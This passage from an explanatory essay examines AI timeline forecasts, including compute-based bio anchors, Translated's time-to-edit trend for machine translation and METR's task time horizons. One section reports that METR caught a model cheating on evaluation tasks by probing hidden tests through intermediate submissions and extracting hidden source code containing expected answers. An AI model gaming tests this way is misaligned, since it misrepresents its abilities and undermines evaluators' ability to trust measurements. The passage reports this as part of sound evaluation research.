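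Cotra repeated this for every anchor to get a probability for every year. In her model, the chance of transformative AI was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late dates, because researchers would in time find other routes to transformative AI. Epoch AI calls the model "one of the first serious attempts" at a concrete forecasting framework.

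Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) puts her median at about 2040 and the chance by 2036 at 35%, up from 15%. The most important reason was that she had lowered the threshold. She had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote scientific worker does, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough, since this would soon lead to the rest. She also found that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as many FLOP as she had assumed. With costs halving every 15 months, a tenfold correction brings the date forward by about four years.

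In Cotra's model, AI doesn't affect the economy until someone trains a transformative system. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) instead models gradual automation, in which AI takes over a growing share of work, including research on chips and algorithms, and so speeds up the development of the next systems. Davidson estimated how much more effective compute it takes to automate all jobs than to automate 20% of them (weighted by economic value), and how fast effective compute would grow in between. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's summary, he expected going from 20% to 100% to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. A later post on the blog, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that including AI's effect on its own development moved the median date from 2053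 to 2043.

### Does the brain set a threshold?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach. He argued that the amount of computation used by a brain, or by evolution, is a poor guide to how much an algorithm needs, because an AI won't use computation the way a brain does. Astral Codex Ten adds that he expected new kinds of method that a steady rate of algorithmic progress couldn't represent, such as those that made it possible to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920.

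Moravec's own figures support the first part of this objection. He estimated that the brain's computing power is equivalent to 10¹⁴ instructions a second, but that a person doing arithmetic manages less than one. A pocket calculator therefore beats a person at arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power, while Deep Blue needed about a thirtieth of it to match Kasparov at chess. The share a machine needs depends on the task and the program, and it changes as algorithms improve. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that in 2019 a network could match AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less training computation.

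Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms but defends the method as useful for limiting the plausible range of dates. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary of the method, argues that some of the report's more extreme milestones will probably be reached this century, which would strongly suggest that transformative AI is feasible. If a project could use as much computation as all of evolution did, it would be surprising if no training method worked. This is a reasonable argument about the century, but it is less secure than it sounds, because the anchor counts only the computation in nervous systems, and evolution also had a whole planet in which to test organisms.

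Astral Codex Ten defends the anchors differently, arguing that removing the strangest ones hardly changes the result because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. It adds that no new method made measurements of compute irrelevant in the first six years after the report. The largest change was probably the arrival, around 2024, of models that spend extra computation on reasoning before they answer, but the blog considers this too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky expected.

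This answers the second half of the objection well. It supports effective compute as a measure of progress, but it doesn't show that 10³⁴ FLOP, or any other number derived from a brain, is the right threshold. Yudkowsky also expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first. Forecasts have since moved to earlier dates, although so far the new kind of method hasn't appeared.

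Another critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, complained that the model's complexity hid a simple assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He also made a point in passing that turned out to matter more, which was that readers should be wary of the forecast for algorithms because Cotra had admitted to spending less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

### How fast effective compute has grown

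In 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with data Epoch AI had collected since. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Davidson had both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. Physical training compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, whereas the forecasts had assumed an annual efficiency gain of about 30%.

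GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained with 10²³ FLOP. Reaching 10³⁴ FLOP, near the middle of Cotra's anchors, would require 100 billion times as much. At 3.6-fold growth a year, this would take twenty years, until 2040. Cotra's own median was later because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. At 10.7-fold growth a year, it would take less than eleven years, until 2031. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030.

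Fast growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹³. Crossing that range takes 54 years with costs halving every 15 months, but under 13 years with effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, if that growth can last long enough.

Cotra's error came from adjusting a measurement in the wrong direction. Hernandez and Brown had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, but not on transformative AI. The reasoning was sensible, but later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where more room for improvement remains. By 2022, a reader of Cotra's update was asking about newer data that suggested a halving every year.

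The model also understated the uncertainty in this number. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, noted that it used single values for the rates of progress in prices and algorithms, where it should have used ranges. The width of Cotra's distribution came mostly from the anchors. If she had also allowed for the possibility that algorithms improve threefold a year, the chance of transformative AI by 2030 would have been well above 8%. Because of problems like this, Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to stress-test compute-based models as thoroughly as others test climate models.

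### Training compute and algorithms in late 2026

The supply of computing power is still growing fast. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. New supply has grown more slowly of late, with the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Spending by the leading companies has grown faster than these chip sales. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, also by You, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year.

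None of this shows the size of a single training run, which companies usually keep secret. Estimates of how fast training runs are growing depend on which models are included. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) cites Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, whose figure is equivalent to more than fivefold growth a year, well above the 3.6-fold in Crox's comparison.

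Outsiders estimate the computing power used in a training run from the number of chips the company probably has. A reader commenting on *My picture of the present in AI* assumed that Anthropic trained its Claude Mythos model on the equivalent of about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months, at 40% of their full speed. These assumptions give about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but each could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

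*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Mythos could be an exception, since the disclosure covers only most of the models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that public estimates have typically been too high. If training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. Some of the world's best models therefore used less than half the computation that the trend implies.

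Training runs account for little of Anthropic's spending. In early 2025 the company told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that its Sonnet 3.7 model did not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). Most of the $10 billion it spends each quarter must pay for other things, such as serving customers and running experiments. A forecaster who inferred the size of training runs from total spending would have greatly overestimated it.

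Better algorithms made up much of the difference, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), an outside study that places many tests on a common scale, estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. That is twice the rate in Crox's comparison and more than four times the rate Cotra assumed. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, a sixfold gain in efficiency would make algorithms' share about 58% on a logarithmic scale.

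The choice between threefold and sixfold annual gains matters when comparing today's models with the anchors. After six years of threefold gains, 10²⁶ physical FLOP is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, compared with about 5 × 10³⁰ after six years of sixfold gains. Both figures fall between Cotra's lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ and the short-horizon anchor of 10³². By early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, AI could already do many tasks that take people hours. If models can do this with less effective compute than even the short-horizon anchor requires, the neural-network anchors may well be too high.

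Epoch AI justified its focus on compute partly by arguing that compute had grown faster than algorithms had improved. By its 2022 summary, training compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while the measured gain from algorithms was only 44-fold. This justification is now much weaker. Extrapolating physical FLOP alone will underestimate progress, and AI could still improve despite a shortage of chips or money.

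Slower growth in computing power could still slow AI down, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), expects that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. A constant growth rate can't represent that possibility, so later models such as the AI Futures Model include feedback from AI to research.

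A further weakness of forecasting from effective compute is that it depends partly on measured model performance. Researchers can count chips without testing a model, but they can measure algorithmic efficiency only by checking how much less computation a newer model needs to reach the same performance. If outsiders overestimate how much computation a model used, they will underestimate its algorithmic efficiency, and the two errors roughly cancel in effective compute. The total is therefore more reliable than its parts, but only because it depends on what the models can do. As algorithms contribute a larger share of effective compute, forecasts based on it become closer to extrapolations of measured performance.

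## Extrapolating human effort on one task: the translation forecast

In December 2022 an Italian company, Translated, published a forecast based directly on measured performance, with no estimate of computing power. Translated (2022) announced that it had quantified "the speed at which we are approaching singularity" for the first time. It used "singularity" much more narrowly than Vinge did, to mean the point at which top professional translators need no more time to correct a machine's translation than to correct a colleague's.

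Translated calls its measure time to edit. A machine suggests a translation of a sentence, a professional checks and corrects it, and the company divides the time this takes by the number of words. According to the company's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, the data cover more than 2 billion edits that 136,000 freelancers made in its translation software, Matecat. TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023) gives an average of about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 seconds at the time of the announcement. The company set the threshold at one second per word, the time a top professional takes to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes.

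The decline was close to a straight line, which surprised Translated. The company had expected sudden drops when translators moved from Google's older statistical system to its neural one, and then to Translated's own ModernMT. It suggests that the drops were smoothed out because translators switched at different times. It also guesses that each step towards human quality is exponentially harder than the last, while computing power, data and algorithms have improved exponentially, so yearly progress stays constant. If that is right, the trend will stop being straight as soon as either rate changes.

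### Two numbers and three curves

Marco Trombetti, the company's chief executive, told TNW that the crossing would come "within this decade" for the ten biggest languages and texts of average complexity. According to the two published values, time to edit fell from 3.5 seconds to two in seven years, or about 0.21 seconds a year. At that rate, it would take another 4.7 years to reach one second. If time to edit instead falls by the same percentage every year, 7.7%, it would take 8.7 years, four years longer.

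Neither curve can be right for long. The straight line reaches zero in about 2031, which would mean that checking a translation takes no time, and the exponential also drops below the one second it takes to read and judge a word. A more natural assumption is that only the excess over one second shrinks. That excess fell from 2.5 seconds to 1, or about 12% a year, and on this curve the time per word approaches one second without reaching it.

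| Assumed curve | Yearly fall | Reaches one second |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.21 seconds | 2026 or 2027 |
| Exponential towards zero | 7.7% of the time to edit | 2030 or 2031 |
| Exponential towards one second | 12% of the excess over one second | Never (1.1 seconds in about 2040) |

Halfway between 2015 and 2022, the three curves stand at 2.75, 2.65 and 2.58 seconds. Two rounded numbers aren't enough to tell the curves apart, but the company probably could with its billions of edits, and its report of a straight line is some evidence for the first. The press coverage doesn't help much. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gives about 3 seconds for 2017, just over 2 for 2022 and a crossing in 2027 or 2028, which is consistent with a fall of about 0.2 seconds a year. But it also puts the yearly fall at a little more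 than a tenth of a second, which would delay the crossing until the early 2030s.

Even so, this is a better design than most of the forecasts described so far. Karnofsky could not find a measure of AI ability to plot that experts would agree on, but seconds of a professional's time are hard to dispute. The measurements come from paid work for real customers, so a developer can't raise the score by training a model on the test questions. The threshold comes from applying the same measure to human work, whereas a threshold of 10³⁴ FLOP or $100 trillion of revenue needs a separate argument. The straight line also gives a date soon enough that the people who drew it could be proved wrong. Almost every job takes a measurable amount of time, so forecasters could use human working time for many tasks besides translation.

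### What else moves the average

The company left out every sentence that the translator didn't change, saying that they "don't provide information about TTE" (time to edit). But this excludes the machine's successes. Suppose a correct sentence takes one second per word to check and a flawed one takes three to check and fix. If the share of flawed sentences falls from 80% to 20%, the average over all sentences falls from 2.6 seconds per word to 1.4, while the average over edited sentences stays at 3. The published series may therefore understate how much machine translation has improved. It may also never reach one second per word, because every sentence in it needed fixing as well as checking.

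Changes in the mix of texts, which range from literature to technical documents, could have the opposite effect. If easy texts take 1.5 seconds per word and hard ones take 3, raising the share of easy texts from half to 80% lowers the average from 2.25 seconds to 1.8, even if the machine hasn't improved. Translated included only six languages with plenty of data and excluded its large customers, whose customised systems do far better than average, but it doesn't describe any correction for changes in subject matter.

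Matecat and the people using it changed too. The company replies that the time to check a perfect translation stayed stable, and that professionals delivered about the same quality throughout. The first point is good evidence that translators didn't just learn to read faster. But the software could still have made corrections quicker, which would lower time to edit without affecting sentences that need no correction. Outsiders can't investigate this because the company published a chart and a description instead of the records.

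A controlled experiment shows how much the language alone can matter. In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) gave the same 112 short English documents to 18 professional translators, three for each of six languages. In each language, every document was translated from scratch, by correcting Google Translate's output, and by correcting a weaker open-source system's output. The translators' median speeds, converted into seconds per word, were as follows.

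| Into | From scratch | Correcting Google Translate | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 4.4 | 2.1 | 119% |
| Turkish | 3.4 | 2.4 | 34% |
| Arabic | 4.6 | 2.8 | 84% |
| Italian | 6.8 | 3.2 | 96% |
| Vietnamese | 5.9 | 4.6 | 32% |
| Ukrainian | 7.5 | 4.9 | 71% |

(The gain is a median in its own right, so it doesn't follow exactly from the other two columns.)

The gap between Dutch and Ukrainian is 2.8 seconds, almost twice the improvement that Translated reported over seven years. Ukrainian isn't one of the company's six languages, but Italian is. Italian took 1.1 seconds longer than Dutch, which equals about five years of progress on the straight line. With only three people per language, some of these differences must come from the individual translators.

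The Turkish and Italian results also show that seconds per word depend on the translator as well as the machine. The Turkish translators corrected Google's output faster than the Italians did, but they were faster at everything, and the machine helped them much less. Dividing editing time by the time the same people need to translate from scratch would remove some of this effect. The experiment also suggests how much the company's exclusion of unedited sentences could matter. Translators accepted roughly a quarter of Google's Dutch and Italian sentences unchanged, compared with about 3% of the Ukrainian and Vietnamese ones.

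### Machines against human translators since 2022

The company later brought its date forward. When it launched its new system, Lara, in February 2025, Translated (2025) expected to reach the "linguistic singularity" by the end of that year, at least a year earlier than the straight line implied. It still defined the event by revision time, but Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* charts progress towards it in errors per thousand words instead.

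Translated's *The Power of Languages* reports that Lara makes 2.4 errors per thousand words. In 2022 the company had given a figure of about 50 for machine translation, and about 5 after two professionals had revised the result. The figures of 2.4 and 50 seem much more likely to count different things in different texts than to show that machines became twenty times more accurate in a little over two years. In a companion test on tourism, finance and technology texts, three professionals judged each sentence, and a majority found Lara's version fit for professional use only 65% of the time. The rival systems scored between 54% and 58%.

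Translated released the third generation of Lara in July 2026. *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) reports that it came first in blind human evaluations on a public set of test texts, narrowly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement gives no figure for time to edit and doesn't mention the singularity. *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*, an undated page on Translated's website, still describes a linear decline and a future singularity. The straight line reaches one second at about the present date, so a single new time-to-edit figure would do much to settle the forecast, but the company doesn't seem to have published one.

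Independent evidence comes from the yearly contest run by WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. Professional annotators mark the errors in each system's output and in a human translation of the same text. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviews the contests in which annotators used the most detailed marking scheme. In 2022 and 2023 the human translation came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it came first in none of the three pairs. It ranked second of 15 from Japanese into Chinese and eighth of 15 from English into Spanish, while two human translations from English into German ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

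The 2025 contest was larger, and its organisers deliberately picked harder texts. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report that the human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. The best systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialised terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

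Under a common definition, which Microsoft researchers proposed and MultiLingual quotes, a machine achieves human parity when its quality scores show no statistically significant difference from those of human translations. By that standard, machines had matched or passed the human reference in most of the 2025 language pairs, sooner than the straight line implied. However, some of the machines' wins were over mediocre human work. The reference isn't necessarily the work of a top professional, which is what Translated's definition requires. Kim and colleagues found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair. In 2023, human translators won two of the three language pairs, but the Chinese–English reference came 12th of 16.

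A machine can also outscore a human translator and still produce a draft that a person can improve. The same three researchers built an automatic evaluator and ran it on the entries to the 2026 contest. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that human translations from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the table, while machine translations that people had corrected had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry. If these rankings are right, professionals still improve on the machine's draft, and time to edit should still be above its floor. But the evaluator is also a program and may favour polished text, so its developers leave it to the contest's human judges to decide.

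Comparisons with unaided translators may become rarer. For the 2026 contest's evaluation task, WMT (2026) planned to supply as references only machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected. Whether translation counts as solved also depends on the texts. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, describes an older WMT test as mostly "solved" by the best systems and the 2026 test as significantly harder.

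### From translation to general intelligence

This trend can date the arrival of general intelligence only if translation is a good proxy for it. Translated argued that it is, because a translator needs an accurate model of reality, and added that many AI researchers consider solving translation "the closest thing" to producing AGI. AI's pioneers believed much the same about chess. Translation is a better proxy, since a sentence can be about anything, but it too has turned out to be possible without general intelligence. Machines outscored the human reference in most of the language pairs tested in 2025, and a year later Lifland and colleagues still thought AI that matches top experts at virtually everything had not arrived.

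Trombetti also made a weaker claim to TNW, that machine translation is "a good predictor of what is coming next in AI". This claim has some support, because researchers used the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for translation before OpenAI used it in its GPT series. But translation now also improves partly because general models do, and the best translator in the 2025 contest was a general-purpose model. A trend in time to edit may therefore be a rough sign of wider progress, though it can't show how far AI has to go in other kinds of work. The company didn't expect translators to become redundant at its singularity, and instead predicted ten times as many requests for professional translation.

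## Extrapolating measured performance across many tasks

The company Translated used human working time to measure how much a machine's draft helps. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses working time to measure how hard a task is. This puts tasks as different as looking up a fact and training an image classifier on one scale, and METR can then find how far up the scale each model gets. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the resulting measure, the time horizon, and extrapolated it.

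### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result as a success or a failure. METR pays skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours.

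Next, METR gives an AI model the same instructions, along with software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on each task. The third step, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* summarises it, is to fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. If p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people t minutes, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

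The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. At a 50% chance the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the time horizon is

h = 2^(α/β)

Suppose α is 3.6 and β is 0.6. The horizon at 50% success is then 2⁶, or 64, minutes. The same curve gives the model an 86% chance of completing an eight-minute task and a 24% chance of completing a four-hour task. METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, and this model's would be about 13 minutes.

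Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If the first model has a horizon of 64 minutes and one released 14 months later has a horizon of 256 minutes, the horizon has doubled twice, or once every seven months.

*How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post by the blogger shash42, argues that this procedure produces a straight line almost automatically, because a new model that solves one more task will nearly always continue the trend. This seems mostly wrong. The logistic curve does turn equal gains in log odds into equal multiples of the horizon, but it doesn't determine how long developers take to achieve each gain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that release dates play no part until the last step. If each gain had taken longer than the one before, the line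 would have bent. The post's other objection, that developers are trying to improve on this kind of task, is harder to answer. Progress may well be slower on work that developers pay less attention to.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the length of time an AI can work by itself. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that a long task has to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. The people METR times have no previous knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

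### From four minutes to a working week

On its first set of 170 tasks, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It predicted that in under five years AI would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to the horizons themselves, but an exponential fitted much better than either. But Jonas Moss argues in a February 2026 post, cited by Nguyen and Fithian, that METR's data aren't enough to distinguish between growth trajectories.

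In January 2026 METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks. The table gives some of the new estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The last row, for a model released soon afterwards, comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
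| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not improved, but the new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A reasonable change of tasks can therefore shorten the measured doubling time by about a fifth.

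The expanded suite soon became too easy as well. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months up to February, described it as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and the suite had few left. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore very wide, with an upper end more than twelve times its lower end (3.6 doublings). Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that she doesn't take the specific number literally.

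On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with a new task suite, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old one (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The best models now have time horizons of about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of them and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

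These figures fit the earlier estimates fairly well. The horizon grew from one hour in February 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026, which is 5.3 doublings in 21 months, or about one every four months. At one doubling every seven months, it would not have reached 40 hours until early 2028. The comparison is rough because METR measured the two horizons on different tasks.

### Why a working year?

A forecaster who wants a date from this trend must choose a threshold, commonly a working year of about 2,000 hours. A horizon of 40 hours has to grow fiftyfold to reach it, which takes 5.6 doublings.

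| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Wait | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 20 months | July 2028 |
| 131 days | January 2026 suite, models since 2023 | 2 years | November 2028 |
| 7 months | Original trend, 2019 to 2025 | 3 years and 3 months | March 2030 |

Calculating when the trend reaches a working year is easy, but it's much less clear why that length should count as surpassing people. The best argument is that someone who can complete a year-long project alone can do most of what a research company needs. But many year-long projects are mainly a series of shorter ones. If a manager can divide a project into week-long pieces, today's models may already be able to do most of them, and the hard part is deciding what the pieces should be. METR wouldn't count such a project as a year-long task, because people could work on the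 pieces separately. Nobody knows how many tasks take a year and can't be divided, and those tasks usually involve working with other people, which METR's tasks leave out.

A 50% success rate also may not be the human level. METR calculates a task's length only from the people who succeeded, leaving out those who failed. People probably fail often on year-long projects, so a model that succeeded half the time might already be better than most professionals. Translated avoided this problem by measuring people's work the same way as the machine's. METR could similarly compare the model's success rate with people's at each task length, but the time horizon alone doesn't include that comparison. Lifland and colleagues stopped relying on the time horizon and turned to coding uplift partly because there was no known threshold.

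Software is also only one kind of work that AGI has to cover. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, though it found similar exponential trends in other fields. If the horizon for another kind of work were 24 minutes today, a hundredth of the one for software, and grew at the same rate, it would reach a working year 6.6 doublings later than software does. That is a delay of two years at the recent rate and almost four at the older one. The delay would be longer if the other work improved more slowly.

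### Human times, cheating and the shape of the curve

In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR relied on an expert's figure for 29% of all 228 tasks because it couldn't get enough valid human times. METR acknowledged that its confidence intervals were still very wide and said it was working on adding more long tasks.

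*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post from late November (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tested how much uncertainty in human completion times affects METR's results. METR treats each time as exact, whereas ErnestScribbler let the times vary and also tried counting failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

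The doubling time is more robust because an error that affects every task equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. If the true horizon today is 2.3 times shorter than METR estimates, the trend reaches a working year 1.2 doublings later, or only about four months at the recent rate.

An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious, because it changes the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data to check. For example, the estimates for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 6.5 doublings apart. If METR's times were right for short tasks but twice as long as they should be for tasks of several hours, the real difference would be 5.5 doublings, and the doubling time would be 18% longer. If more skilled people did attempt the harder tasks, the effect would be the opposite,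 because METR's times for long tasks would be too short.

Models can also pass a task without doing it properly. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

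No way of scoring runs in which a model cheated is neutral. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures assumes it couldn't have done the work honestly. METR said its measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on this choice. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the choice also affects the estimated doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian criticise METR's formula, in which METR assumes that the log odds of success fall by the same amount each time a task's length doubles. They replaced log₂(t) with a spline, a flexible curve, and refitted the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. For these models, a task that takes people half an hour is hardly more difficult than one that takes them two minutes. Raising the horizon from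 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that the spline wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the groups of related tasks and used the rest to predict the results on them. Their curves did better than the straight line on all 12 measures. The improvement came largely from models of GPT-4's generation, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agree. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

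Their model also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. When they rescaled these scores and plotted them over METR's horizons, the two were almost identical. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its figures in minutes are wrong.

This doesn't help much with the extrapolation to a working year, which depends on the minutes being right. Nguyen and Fithian studied tasks that take people 30 hours at most, and see no reason why the straight line has to continue beyond that. If a year-long task is hardly more difficult for AI than a week-long one, the horizon could go from a week to a year within a few months. The horizon could also stall while models keep improving as fast as before, if the year-long task is far more difficult.

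### Combining tests on one scale

METR's tasks mostly involve software. A broader measure has to combine existing benchmarks, whose scores aren't comparable. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The best model scored 13.4% when the exam came out, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%. The exam is clearly harder than MMLU, an older test of the same kind, but we can't tell from the scores how much harder it is.

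The Epoch Capabilities Index solves this problem with overlapping tests. It comes from the same work by Ho and colleagues as the sixfold estimate for algorithmic efficiency. The index gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and assumes that the expected score depends on the gap between them. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 88%. Those scores correspond to log odds of zero and about two, so B is about two units above A. On a hard test that A never took, B scores 50% and model C scores 88%. C is then about two units above B and four above A, so the index would predict a score of about 98% for C on the easy test. The real calculation does this for many models and tests at once, and also estimates how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones.

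Such chains allow comparisons between models released years apart, even if the older ones would score zero on today's tests and the newer ones 100% on the old tests. On the index, progress became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. METR's January figures show a similar change, with a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with 196 days for the whole period. The two measures aren't independent, because they cover many of the same models. But the index uses many tests that METR didn't design, so the acceleration is less likely to come from METR's choice of tasks. Progress may have sped up again since, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports for Anthropic's models.

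Unlike the time horizon, the index has no natural unit. Adding 100 to every model's ability and every test's difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so no value can by itself mean "human level". Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks. People could be placed on the scale by taking the same tests, but it isn't clear which people should take them. A chemist may do well on the chemistry questions and badly on the law ones. METR wrote in March 2025 that models already outperformed experts on most exam-style problems, but those models couldn't do the experts' jobs. A human score on this index would therefore be a poor threshold for judging whether AI has surpassed people in general.

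### Work that a program can't score

A program can check the results of most of these tests, and this is the easiest kind of work to train models on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success, which requires a quick and reliable signal. Developers can get this signal by running code or by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Choosing a new research direction provides no such signal, because the results may take months to arrive and researchers may disagree about what they mean.

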